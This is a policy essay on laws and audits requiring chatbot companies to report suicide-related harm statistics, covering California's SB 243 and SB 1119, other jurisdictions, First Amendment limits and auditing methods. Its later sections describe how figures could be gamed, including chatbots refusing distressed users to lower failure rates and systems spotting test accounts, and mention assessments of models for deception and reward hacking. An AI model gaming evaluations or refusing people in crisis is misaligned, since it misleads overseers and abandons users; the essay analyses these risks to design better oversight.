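An Assembly analysis of SB 243, in the bill's legislative record from CalMatters (2025), suggests that the law may not cover general-purpose chatbots, because it contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions. But TechNet, an industry group, complained during the same debate that the definition still included general-purpose models, and legislators left it in place. In 2026 they used the same definition in a second law, which they named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. They probably meant that law to apply to ChatGPT, which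 suggests that the definition covers it.

Washington's definition is similar but leaves out the words about social needs. In California's law, those words seem to add a condition that a chatbot must meet along with the others, so Washington's law should cover at least as many general assistants as California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, suggests instead that the words may widen California's law.

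Oregon's law is narrower. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship or companionship by doing all three of the following things: remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a personal dialogue. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant and that ChatGPT mostly responds rather than starting conversations. Even a company that makes a companion app might escape the law by removing the unprompted questions. A company could therefore have to report a referral count for the same chatbot in the other two states but not in Oregon.

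### How SB 243 lost its harder questions

The version of SB 243 that Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025 would have required companies to report four numbers, but the legislature removed all four.

| Version | What companies would have reported each year |
| --- | --- |
| 30 January 2025 | Times the company detected suicidal ideation in minors; suicide attempts by those minors; their deaths by suicide; times a chatbot raised suicide itself |
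| 24 March | Detected ideation in minors; times a chatbot raised suicide |
| 28 March | The same two numbers, now for users of all ages |
| 21 April | The same, sent to the Office of Suicide Prevention, which would post the data |
| 4 September | Crisis referrals, plus descriptions of protocols |

The first cut is the easiest to defend, because companies usually can't tell whether a user later attempted suicide and so could not have fulfilled a duty to report every attempt. But legislators could have limited the duty to attempts and deaths that companies knew about.

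The September cuts did more damage. They removed the count of times a chatbot raised suicide, which was the closest thing in the bill to a measure of the chatbot's own failures. They also removed the detection count. It shared many of the referral count's flaws, but comparing the two would have shown whether companies detected suicidal users and then gave them no referral. The same amendments removed independent audits and, according to an Assembly analysis, replaced them with "self-reporting".

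TechNet and its allies had argued that yearly reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support after the September amendments and called the remaining bill "little more than value signaling". That exaggerates the weakness of the law as a whole, which still requires crisis protocols and lets injured users sue, but it is a more accurate criticism of the reporting clause.

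The September amendments also required companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", even though the same amendments removed the duty to report how often companies detect it. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 1, and the governor signed it on 13 October 2025. Two weeks later, OpenAI published its estimate of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning, so at least one large company could produce a figure much like the one the bill had required before the amendments.

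### Testing the referral count on two companies

Suppose two companies, Harbor and Lantern, each have 10 million users. In a year, 100,000 conversations on each service show signs of suicidal thinking. Harbor's classifier finds 90% of them and Lantern's finds 30%. Each company's chatbot shows a referral whenever its classifier flags a conversation. Both chatbots reply badly in 1% of the suicidal conversations their classifier finds and 10% of those it misses.

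| | Harbor | Lantern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Referrals in suicidal conversations | 90,000 | 30,000 |
| Referrals shown by mistake | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Crisis referral count | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Suicidal conversations with a bad reply | 1,900 | 7,300 |

Lantern's chatbot replies badly almost four times as often as Harbor's, but a newspaper that compared the published counts would probably conclude that Harbor had the bigger problem.

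Suppose Lantern copies Harbor's classifier. Its count rises from 32,000 to 100,000, while its bad replies fall by about three-quarters. If it instead keeps its poor classifier and doubles its users, its count rises to 64,000 and its bad replies double. The count rises in both cases, and nobody could tell from the report which had happened.

A company that wanted to look responsible could also show a hotline number to everyone who typed the word "sad". That might add a million referrals without helping many people, and users might learn to ignore the message. The count also leaves out the rest of the reply, so a conversation in which a chatbot gave the hotline number and then helped the user write a suicide note would still count as a referral. The count doesn't show whether anyone called the hotline, either.

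Still, the referral count has advantages. A company can get it from its logs in an afternoon, which matters when a law applies to tiny companies as well as OpenAI. An inspector can check that the message appeared, and nobody has to read private conversations, judge what users meant or diagnose them. An extremely low count would also be informative, because a service with 10 million users and no referrals almost certainly has a protocol that doesn't work.

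The easiest improvement would be to add three more numbers to the report: total users, the number of different users who received a referral, and the share of suicidal conversations in a random sample that contained a referral. The last number would immediately reveal Lantern's low referral rate, which would be only 30%. California would first have to repeal the rule that limits the report to the listed items.

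### Adam's Law: audits without public statistics

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's second chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 with support from OpenAI, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply to companies that let under-18s use their chatbots. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children, including severe psychological harm, and record what it has done about them. This resembles a special report after a major model change, but the company doesn't have to publish the assessment, only a child safety policy that describes its safeguards in general terms.

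Companies must also pay for an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before they first release a chatbot if that is later, and then every two years. They need an extra audit before any major change that their own assessment shows will increase the risk to children. Each company must send the attorney general a summary of each audit and post a "high-level" summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause, the company can redact trade secrets, and the state's copy is confidential.

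Like SB 243, SB 1119 originally required more than the final law does. In April 2026, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) described it and its Assembly companion bill, AB 2023, as requiring yearly risk assessments. Earlier drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) would also have sent every audit report to the attorney general, who would have issued a yearly public report on them from 2028. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that this public report would mean "major costs annually". The final law requires neither the yearly assessments nor the yearly public report. AB 2023 had reached the Senate Judiciary Committee by late June, but SB 1119 was the version legislators passed.

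Replacing yearly assessments with assessments before each release was probably an improvement, because ChatGPT's default model changes several times a year. Dropping the public report was a loss, because an auditor may find that a chatbot fails one suicidal teenager in twenty, and the public may read only that the company has a documented crisis protocol.

Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Audits are expensive, so some exemption makes sense, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. A companion app with 5 million teenage users and $50 million in revenue could go without an audit for years. A threshold based on the number of under-18 users would target the risk more directly, although companies would have a reason to underestimate that number.

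Besides objecting to the cost, business groups argued in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that there were not yet enough qualified AI auditors and that "severe" emotional harm is highly subjective, because children differ so much in their resilience. The second point is fair, but it is also a reason to use simple numbers that two auditors could check and agree on, such as how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm in a fixed set of tests.

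Adam's Law adds two ways to learn about individual cases. Companies must let third parties report incidents to them, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 1 January 2028. When a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. It doesn't have to tell the state about the death, although requiring it to send one short notice would add little work beyond preserving the records.

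California's legislature created the state's new audit duty. In January 2026, OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media had merged their rival proposals for a children's AI safety ballot measure into one that also called for independent audits.

### Other states and Congress

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

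At least three of the twelve, listed in the table above, require the number of those referrals to be published. A duty to have a protocol doesn't include a duty to publish that number. Some states make companies post the protocol itself, which describes what the company intends to do but not how often it succeeds. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) uses "transparency reporting" for anything that a company must send to an attorney general or publish on its website, so a state can appear in that column without requiring any statistics.

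Other states define the scope more clearly. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which plainly includes ChatGPT. New York added a second law on 28 October 2026 that restricts twelve kinds of companion features for under-18s. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) believes that this law can also apply to general-purpose assistants.

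Companies can reasonably complain about inconsistency, with 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. One federal definition and one report would be cheaper for them and more useful to readers than a dozen incompatible counts. In late August 2026, Gluck and Fryc were following three federal bills: the KIDS Act, which had passed the House of Representatives, and the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, which had cleared Senate committees. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

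Some companies would prefer a federal system with fewer duties. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that AI executives met President Trump in September to endorse a plan that favours self-regulation over government oversight. If a federal law cancelled the state counts without replacing them, readers would have even less data than they have now.

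### A power the Federal Trade Commission already has

Congress might not need to pass a new law to make AI chatbot companies report harm statistics. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

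The FTC issued its 2025 orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Those orders were a one-off, but section 6(b) also lets the agency demand annual reports in a form it chooses. It has used this power for decades to collect sales and advertising figures from cigarette companies, and it publishes the totals.

The FTC could therefore require the seven companies to send it distress rates and failure rates every year, under common definitions. The agency can't freely publish a company's confidential commercial information, so the public might see only combined figures for the industry. Those would show whether the problem was growing but not which chatbot was the most dangerous. A future commission could also stop collecting the figures at any time, so a statute would be more dependable.

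### Incident reports in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to someone's health that the AI directly or indirectly led to. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of how many people use it.

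A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds deadlines. A company should report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to health, including mental health, within 15 days. These are close to the deadlines for drug companies. But the reports go to officials, not the public, and a company need not report harm it doesn't know about. The AI Act has a similar duty for "high-risk" systems, which don't normally include general-purpose chatbots. The EU's separate rules for large platforms require regular public reports, but not on users' distress.

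Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand yearly transparency reports from the largest services. Parliament wrote it in 2023 mainly for social media and search engines, and as passed it largely leaves out chatbots that talk only to their user and don't search the web. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device, in which case its maker must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator. So a small therapy app can face stricter reporting rules than a general chatbot that many more people use for the same purpose.

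Australia's approach is more flexible. Its eSafety Commissioner can order online services to report, once or at regular intervals, on how they meet the government's safety expectations. In October 2025 the commissioner sent one-off notices to four companion chatbot companies, including Character.AI's maker, asking how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm. The commissioner had already ordered large technology companies to report every six months for two years on child sexual abuse material. Requiring regular reports from chatbot companies under the same power would let the commissioner test questions and replace the bad ones before Parliament wrote them into law.

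### The constitutional limit in the United States

American legislators have less freedom to require reports than Australia's commissioner because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. A company can argue that a mandatory report is compelled speech. The result depends largely on which test the court applies.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, Oregon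 and Washington, later held that protecting public health and safety can also justify such a rule.

Strict scrutiny, the demanding test, requires the government to show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. Courts usually strike down laws they review under this test.

California's AB 587, a 2022 law, shows how a reporting duty can become subject to the demanding test. It required social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and on how many posts they had flagged in each category. X sued. A district court applied *Zauderer* and temporarily let the law stand, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024).

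The appeals court reasoned that the reports were not advertising and went beyond facts about a product by pushing each company to take a public position on contested political questions, such as which opinions count as hate speech. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that X would probably win. In February 2025 California settled the case and agreed not to enforce those parts of the law.

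A chatbot law that requires companies to report only numbers could still be blocked in court. When the court blocked AB 587's requirement to report definitions, it also blocked the requirement to report numbers, because companies could count posts only by sorting them into the disputed categories. The legal risk depends on how much judgement a company needs to produce the figure, and how controversial that judgement is.

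On that basis, the crisis referral count is in the strongest position. It records something that the company's own product did, and nobody needs to hold an opinion about suicide to count it. A count of known deaths is nearly as safe if the report doesn't have to state that the chatbot caused them. A distress rate is harder to defend, since the company must decide which messages show suicidal planning. Clinicians do disagree about borderline cases, but that isn't the sort of political disagreement that troubled the court in *X Corp.*

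A failure rate carries the most risk, because the company has to announce how often its product fell short of a standard that the state wrote. In a second Ninth Circuit decision from 2024, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court considered a California law that made online companies write assessments of how their services might expose children to harmful material. It found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions about what could harm children. The risk assessments in Adam's Law could face the same objection, although they concern what a company's own chatbot does rather than what other people post.

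Companies could also challenge the requirement to report any of these figures, including the referral count. A report to a state office isn't an advertisement and doesn't offer anyone a product, so a court that followed *X Corp.* closely might refuse to apply *Zauderer* at all. The state could reply that businesses have long had to report facts about accidents, pollution and drug side effects, and that applying strict scrutiny to all such requirements would endanger much of ordinary regulation. Other appeals courts have been more sympathetic to disclosure rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit used *Zauderer* to uphold a Texas law that requires social platforms to publish figures on content moderation twice a year. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2024 for other reasons, so its reasoning is still useful but no longer binding.

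The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that an earlier version of SB 243 would face strict scrutiny because its crisis protocols regulated speech about suicide, and that its wording was too vague to be upheld. It also objected to the warning that chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which assumes that every chatbot is risky. But the foundation accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, and the passages from it in the legislature's analysis contain no objection to the yearly report. By keeping a count and dropping the harder measures, California legislators may therefore have chosen the part of the bill that was easiest to defend in court.

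Lawmakers could require more without running into the same legal problem as AB 587. The regulator could write the definitions and label the results as figures under the state's method, so that no company has to endorse them. Companies could add their own explanation next to each number. For the failure rate, the law could require companies to hand over a random sample of anonymised replies for officials or independent clinicians to grade. Companies would then supply only facts, and any opinion would be the state's. Sharing conversations creates privacy problems that reporting a count doesn't, so this would work only with strict limits on who can read them.

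A law should also make reporting each figure a separate duty. If a court then struck down the requirement to report the failure rate, companies would still have to report distress rates, known deaths and crisis referrals.

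## How companies respond to mandatory reporting, and how to check their figures

Companies that must publish harm figures may respond by making their products safer, or by finding other ways to make the figures look better. Restaurants, water suppliers and surgeons have reported under such rules for decades and have done both. Chatbot companies probably would too, so a reporting law needs checks to establish whether an improved figure reflects a safer product.

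### Restaurants, tap water and heart surgery

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display to customers. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earned an A. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They concluded in 2003 that the grades had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and the study became standard evidence for disclosure laws.

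The result doesn't hold up. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with more hospital data, better methods and a second dataset of reported infections. They noted that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so hospital admissions there were likely to fall anyway. They found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

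A chatbot law could get undeserved credit in the same way. Legislators often act after a run of widely reported deaths, and the numbers may then fall whether or not the law helps.

The evidence from drinking water is better. American suppliers must report on water quality every year, and those serving at least 10,000 customers must mail the report to their customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing rule cut violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. Smaller suppliers, which didn't have to mail their reports, served as a comparison group that faced the same weather and regulators.

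But the suppliers also test their own water. A large supplier violates the rule on coliform bacteria if more than 5% of its samples in a month test positive. A supplier with 3 positive samples out of 50 is over the limit at 6%, but 20 more clean samples would bring it down to 4.3%. In a second study, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found that suppliers did take extra samples strategically, and that there would have been many more violations if they hadn't. The mailed reports may still have improved the water, but some of the measured fall in violations could have come from extra sampling.

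Public reporting on heart surgery is a more worrying precedent. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, an apparent success for public reporting.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues (2003) checked whether the report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had really benefited patients. They compared Medicare records of elderly patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as at those who had surgery, so a surgeon couldn't improve the result by turning a patient away. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to other states. Their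 hospital bills for the year before the operation, a rough measure of illness, were about 4% to 5% lower. Surgeons did more operations, mostly on healthier people, while sicker heart attack patients cost more to treat and had worse outcomes.

In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors published by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein in 1996, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Hospitals also began recording more illnesses, which gets them a more generous adjustment even if their patients are no sicker. In New York, the share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease on their records rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years, according to Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995).

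The Dranove study's design is worth copying. A regulator should judge a chatbot company on everyone who showed signs of distress, including people the chatbot refused to talk to. The study has critics, partly because its data cover only the first few years of the report cards.

### Crash reports without mileage

The closest American example of mandatory incident reporting for AI products comes from the car industry. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving self-driving vehicles or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human supervises.

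| | Original order, 2021 | After the amendment of June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crashes, such as those with a death or someone taken to hospital | Within one day, with an update after ten | Within five days |
| Other crashes of self-driving vehicles | Monthly | Monthly, if damage is likely to exceed $1,000 |
| Driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was that a vehicle needed towing | Reportable | Not reportable |

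A crash counts if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second earlier. A chatbot law needs a similar rule for deaths. It could count any death that the company learns of within 30 days of a conversation about suicide, even if the user's last conversation was about something else.

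NHTSA published its first figures in June 2022. Companies had reported 392 driver-assistance crashes in about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. Many headlines said Tesla accounted for 70% of the crashes, although NHTSA had warned that the data didn't include how many vehicles had each system or how far they had driven.

Tesla had about 830,000 vehicles with these systems on American roads at the time, and Honda had about six million. That works out at 33 crashes per 100,000 vehicles for Tesla and 1.5 for Honda, which makes Tesla look even worse. Dividing by the number of vehicles is the wrong comparison, though, because drivers may use one system on every trip and another hardly ever. Teslas also report crashes to the company automatically, while Honda often had to rely on drivers telling it. The fairest comparison would be crashes per mile with the system switched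 on, which the order didn't require companies to report.

A chatbot company with a good classifier would face Tesla's problem when readers compared it with a rival that hardly looked.

Companies can also leave out the worst part of an incident. In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA didn't mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Video from the car showed what had happened. A conversation log would show what happened in a chatbot incident, as long as the company has to keep it.

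### How chatbot companies could improve their figures without helping users

Chatbot companies could respond to a reporting law in at least five unhelpful ways. Each would improve one published figure but would be detectable from a second figure.

| Response | What would look better | Figure that would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring less, for example by checking only conversations in English | Distress rate | Share of all conversations the classifier covered, and its sensitivity in each language |
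| Narrowing the definition of a case | Distress rate | The rate for any suicidal thoughts, next to the rate for planning |
| Sending hotline messages to everyone | Crisis referral count | Share of referrals shown in conversations without signs of distress |
| Refusing to talk to distressed users | Failure rate | Share of distress conversations that the chatbot ended or refused to continue |
| Moving distressed users to an uncounted product | Distress and failure rates | Number of users and hours of use for every product, and how many users the company moved |

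Few of these responses require bad faith. A lawyer worried about liability would naturally suggest ending any conversation about suicide, and a product manager might think that more hotline messages can only help.

The most dangerous way for a company to respond is to make its chatbot refuse difficult conversations, and a carelessly written law would reward this. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies a week in conversations about suicide, and 500 (5%) are poor. The company then makes it refuse to continue the hardest conversations, which account for 4,000 of the replies and 400 of the poor ones. The failure rate drops to 100 in 6,000, or 1.7%, and the company can announce a two-thirds improvement, even though many people in serious trouble now get a refusal. The standard should therefore count an abrupt refusal as a poor reply, and the company should publish how often it happens.

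It is easier to detect that a company has narrowed its definition of a harm if the report also includes a broader measure. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide and 0.45% show any suicidal thoughts. If the company starts to label vague plans as thoughts, the first figure might fall to 0.12% while the second stays at 0.45%. A real improvement would usually lower both. A fall in only the first doesn't prove cheating, but it gives auditors a reason to check how the company labels plans.

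Moving users takes more effort, but it could greatly lower a company's reported rate. If a service has 900 million weekly users and 1.35 million of them show signs of suicidal planning, its rate is 0.15%. If it steers 300,000 of those people to a separate wellness app that the law doesn't cover, its rate falls to about 0.12%.

Reports can also count users in the wrong age group. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to its teen version, even when the testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said that its age prediction relies on several signals and can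 take up to two weeks. Until the account is reclassified, a report would count a distressed 13-year-old as an adult. Companies should therefore estimate how many of their adult accounts belong to children.

### Re-labelling conversations and planting new ones

An auditor can check a failure rate by having other clinicians regrade a random sample of the replies the company graded, without seeing the original grades. The auditor, rather than the company, has to draw the sample. The company should also freeze its list of conversations at the data lock point so that it can't later remove those that reflect badly on it.

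An auditor can check a company's reported rate of poor replies by re-grading a fairly small sample. If the company reports 3.5%, an auditor who re-grades 500 replies should find about 17 or 18 poor ones. If the real rate is 7%, the auditor should find about 35, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

Some disagreement between raters is normal. Moore and colleagues, who labelled the chat logs of people with delusions, measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. On a sample of 560 messages, kappa was 0.613 between the researchers and 0.566 between the researchers and an AI model. An auditor should therefore have two clinicians grade each reply and measure how often they disagree. The company's labels are suspicious only if they differ from the clinicians' grades more than the two clinicians'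 grades differ from each other, or if the differences mostly favour the company.

Re-labelling is much less useful for finding cases the classifier missed. If one unflagged user in 20,000 shows signs of suicidal planning, an auditor who reads the chats of 2,000 unflagged users will probably find nobody.

An auditor can estimate how many cases a company's classifier misses by planting test conversations, which doesn't require reading real users' messages. Clinicians write realistic dialogues, testers enter them from ordinary-looking accounts, and the auditor later asks the company which ones the classifier flagged. If the company reported a sensitivity of 80%, the classifier should flag about 400 of 500 such conversations, give or take 18. If it flags only 350, its real sensitivity on these conversations is about 70%. The auditor should then give the company a list of the test accounts to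 remove from its statistics, because 500 invented cases would far outnumber the real ones on a small app.

Scripted conversations may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones, so the measured sensitivity is only approximate. The company might also learn to spot the test accounts. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped uncover the fraud by driving the cars on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Test accounts should likewise resemble ordinary use, with months of homework questions and recipes in their histories.

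### What an auditor's approval covers

The best-known outside audit of platform statistics is Meta's. The company announced in August 2020 that it would seek an audit, and published the results in May 2022. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the figures were fairly stated and that Meta's internal controls were well designed and working.

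EY's check is useful assurance that Meta didn't invent or miscalculate its numbers. But EY used Meta's own definitions, so a misleading measure could pass. In the same quarter, Instagram reported a 98.4% proactive rate for suicide and self-injury content, which didn't show how much of that content it had missed. An auditor of chatbot statistics would need definitions from a regulator and a duty to say whether a correct figure is likely to mislead.

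AI companies have recently begun to give outsiders access for a different purpose. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, so they shouldn't, for example, own shares in the company.

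OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring systems, and whether its models behave as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model exploits flaws in how it is scored).

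In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said that OpenAI's pilot programme for outside assessors fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz's view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) seems fairer. He agreed that the pilot doesn't meet that pledge, but welcomed it because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

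Neither company announced an assessment of how many users are in distress or how often its chatbot fails them. Of the announced topics, manipulation and safeguards are the closest to users' wellbeing, but an assessor could study both without checking the 0.15% rate of suicidal planning that OpenAI published in 2025. Adding such an assessment would be a fairly small step, since Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors, had already tested how chatbots from several companies respond to simulated users in crisis.

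The first results also show that a company can limit what an outside assessor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions because they protect information that could accelerate other developers, but accepted that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

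Anthropic's reason for secrecy would be much weaker for user harm statistics, because a competitor couldn't build a better model by learning what share of Claude's users are suicidal. Any audit of chatbot statistics should copy the terms METR negotiated, which let it reveal that Anthropic had redacted METR's report and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

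### What outsiders found when they tested ChatGPT for Teens

Outside testers can sometimes check a safety feature without access to the company. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 with what its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* called "stronger built-in safety protections", including an expanded system for alerting parents when a teenager might be in danger. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, about half before the launch and half after, and published its results on 7 October.

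The institute tested the alerts by creating more than a dozen new teen accounts and linking each to a parent's account. Testers played four invented teenagers in a crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. One of the teenagers asked ChatGPT for a plan to end her life. No parent account received an alert.

OpenAI objected that the test was unfair because a new link takes several hours to become active. It told the Associated Press that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before then (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, ABC News, 2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute checked its accounts and found that some had been active for less than the roughly three hours OpenAI specified and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the institute stood by its conclusion.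 Fowler, who writes from inside the institute, also mentions failures "well beyond that window" (*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026).

OpenAI's objection is serious, and the institute could have answered it better by publishing how many accounts had passed the three-hour mark. A system that worked half the time would produce no alerts in about 6% of tests with four such accounts, but in only 0.1% of tests with ten. The objection also confirms that parents who link an account during an emergency may get no alerts for several hours. OpenAI described the delay on its help pages only after the institute's test, so the test gave parents useful information even if OpenAI is right about the method.

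The institute did receive four alerts in its wider testing, all on accounts that had discussed sensitive subjects for weeks. Before the launch, one alert came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The two alerts after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects. In a November 2025 test by Common Sense Media, alerts took between 24 hours and more than 48, when they came at all, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Alerts may have become faster, although four are too few to be sure. The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history, which would leave a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time unprotected.

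The institute also measured how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in trouble. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts should be answered with a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or general medical help.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before the launch | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a hotline | 33% | 23% |
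| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals is probably too big to be chance, but the fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. For suicide and self-harm prompts alone, hotline referrals fell from 88% to 77%, while the share that received any resource stayed at 88%.

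It is hard to say whether the new teen features caused these changes, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, about two-thirds of the way through the institute's first round of tests. Some of the comparison is probably between an older model and a newer one. The institute acknowledged that a change of model could have affected its results, and that it hadn't measured how often its raters agreed.

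Fried reported that OpenAI also told Axios its larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s. The two findings could both be true, since ChatGPT may be showing more hotline messages overall but showing them less often to the teenagers who need them. In the institute's tests, it gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which called for one. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the share of referrals that appeared in conversations with signs of distress, and the share of those conversations that included a referral.

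The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it is "funded by both philanthropy and industry", including companies whose products it evaluates, and the Associated Press reported that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. The institute still gave ChatGPT its worst rating, so the money evidently didn't buy a favourable result. But a reporting scheme shouldn't depend on companies' willingness to fund their critics.

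The Family Online Safety Institute ran a similar test with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found weaknesses that included delayed enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A law could stop companies from suing or banning testers who give a false age in a good-faith safety test.

### Letting researchers see real conversations

To study real users, researchers need conversations from either the company or the users. Moore and colleagues asked people to donate their chat logs, which requires no permission from the company. Donors can give informed consent, but researchers can't use their logs to check a company-wide rate.

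Europe has a more powerful tool in the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request unpublished data from the largest services to study serious risks, including risks to mental wellbeing. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. Now that the European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the act, researchers should be able to ask OpenAI for the data behind a distress rate. OpenAI could ask to have a request changed if sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken security.

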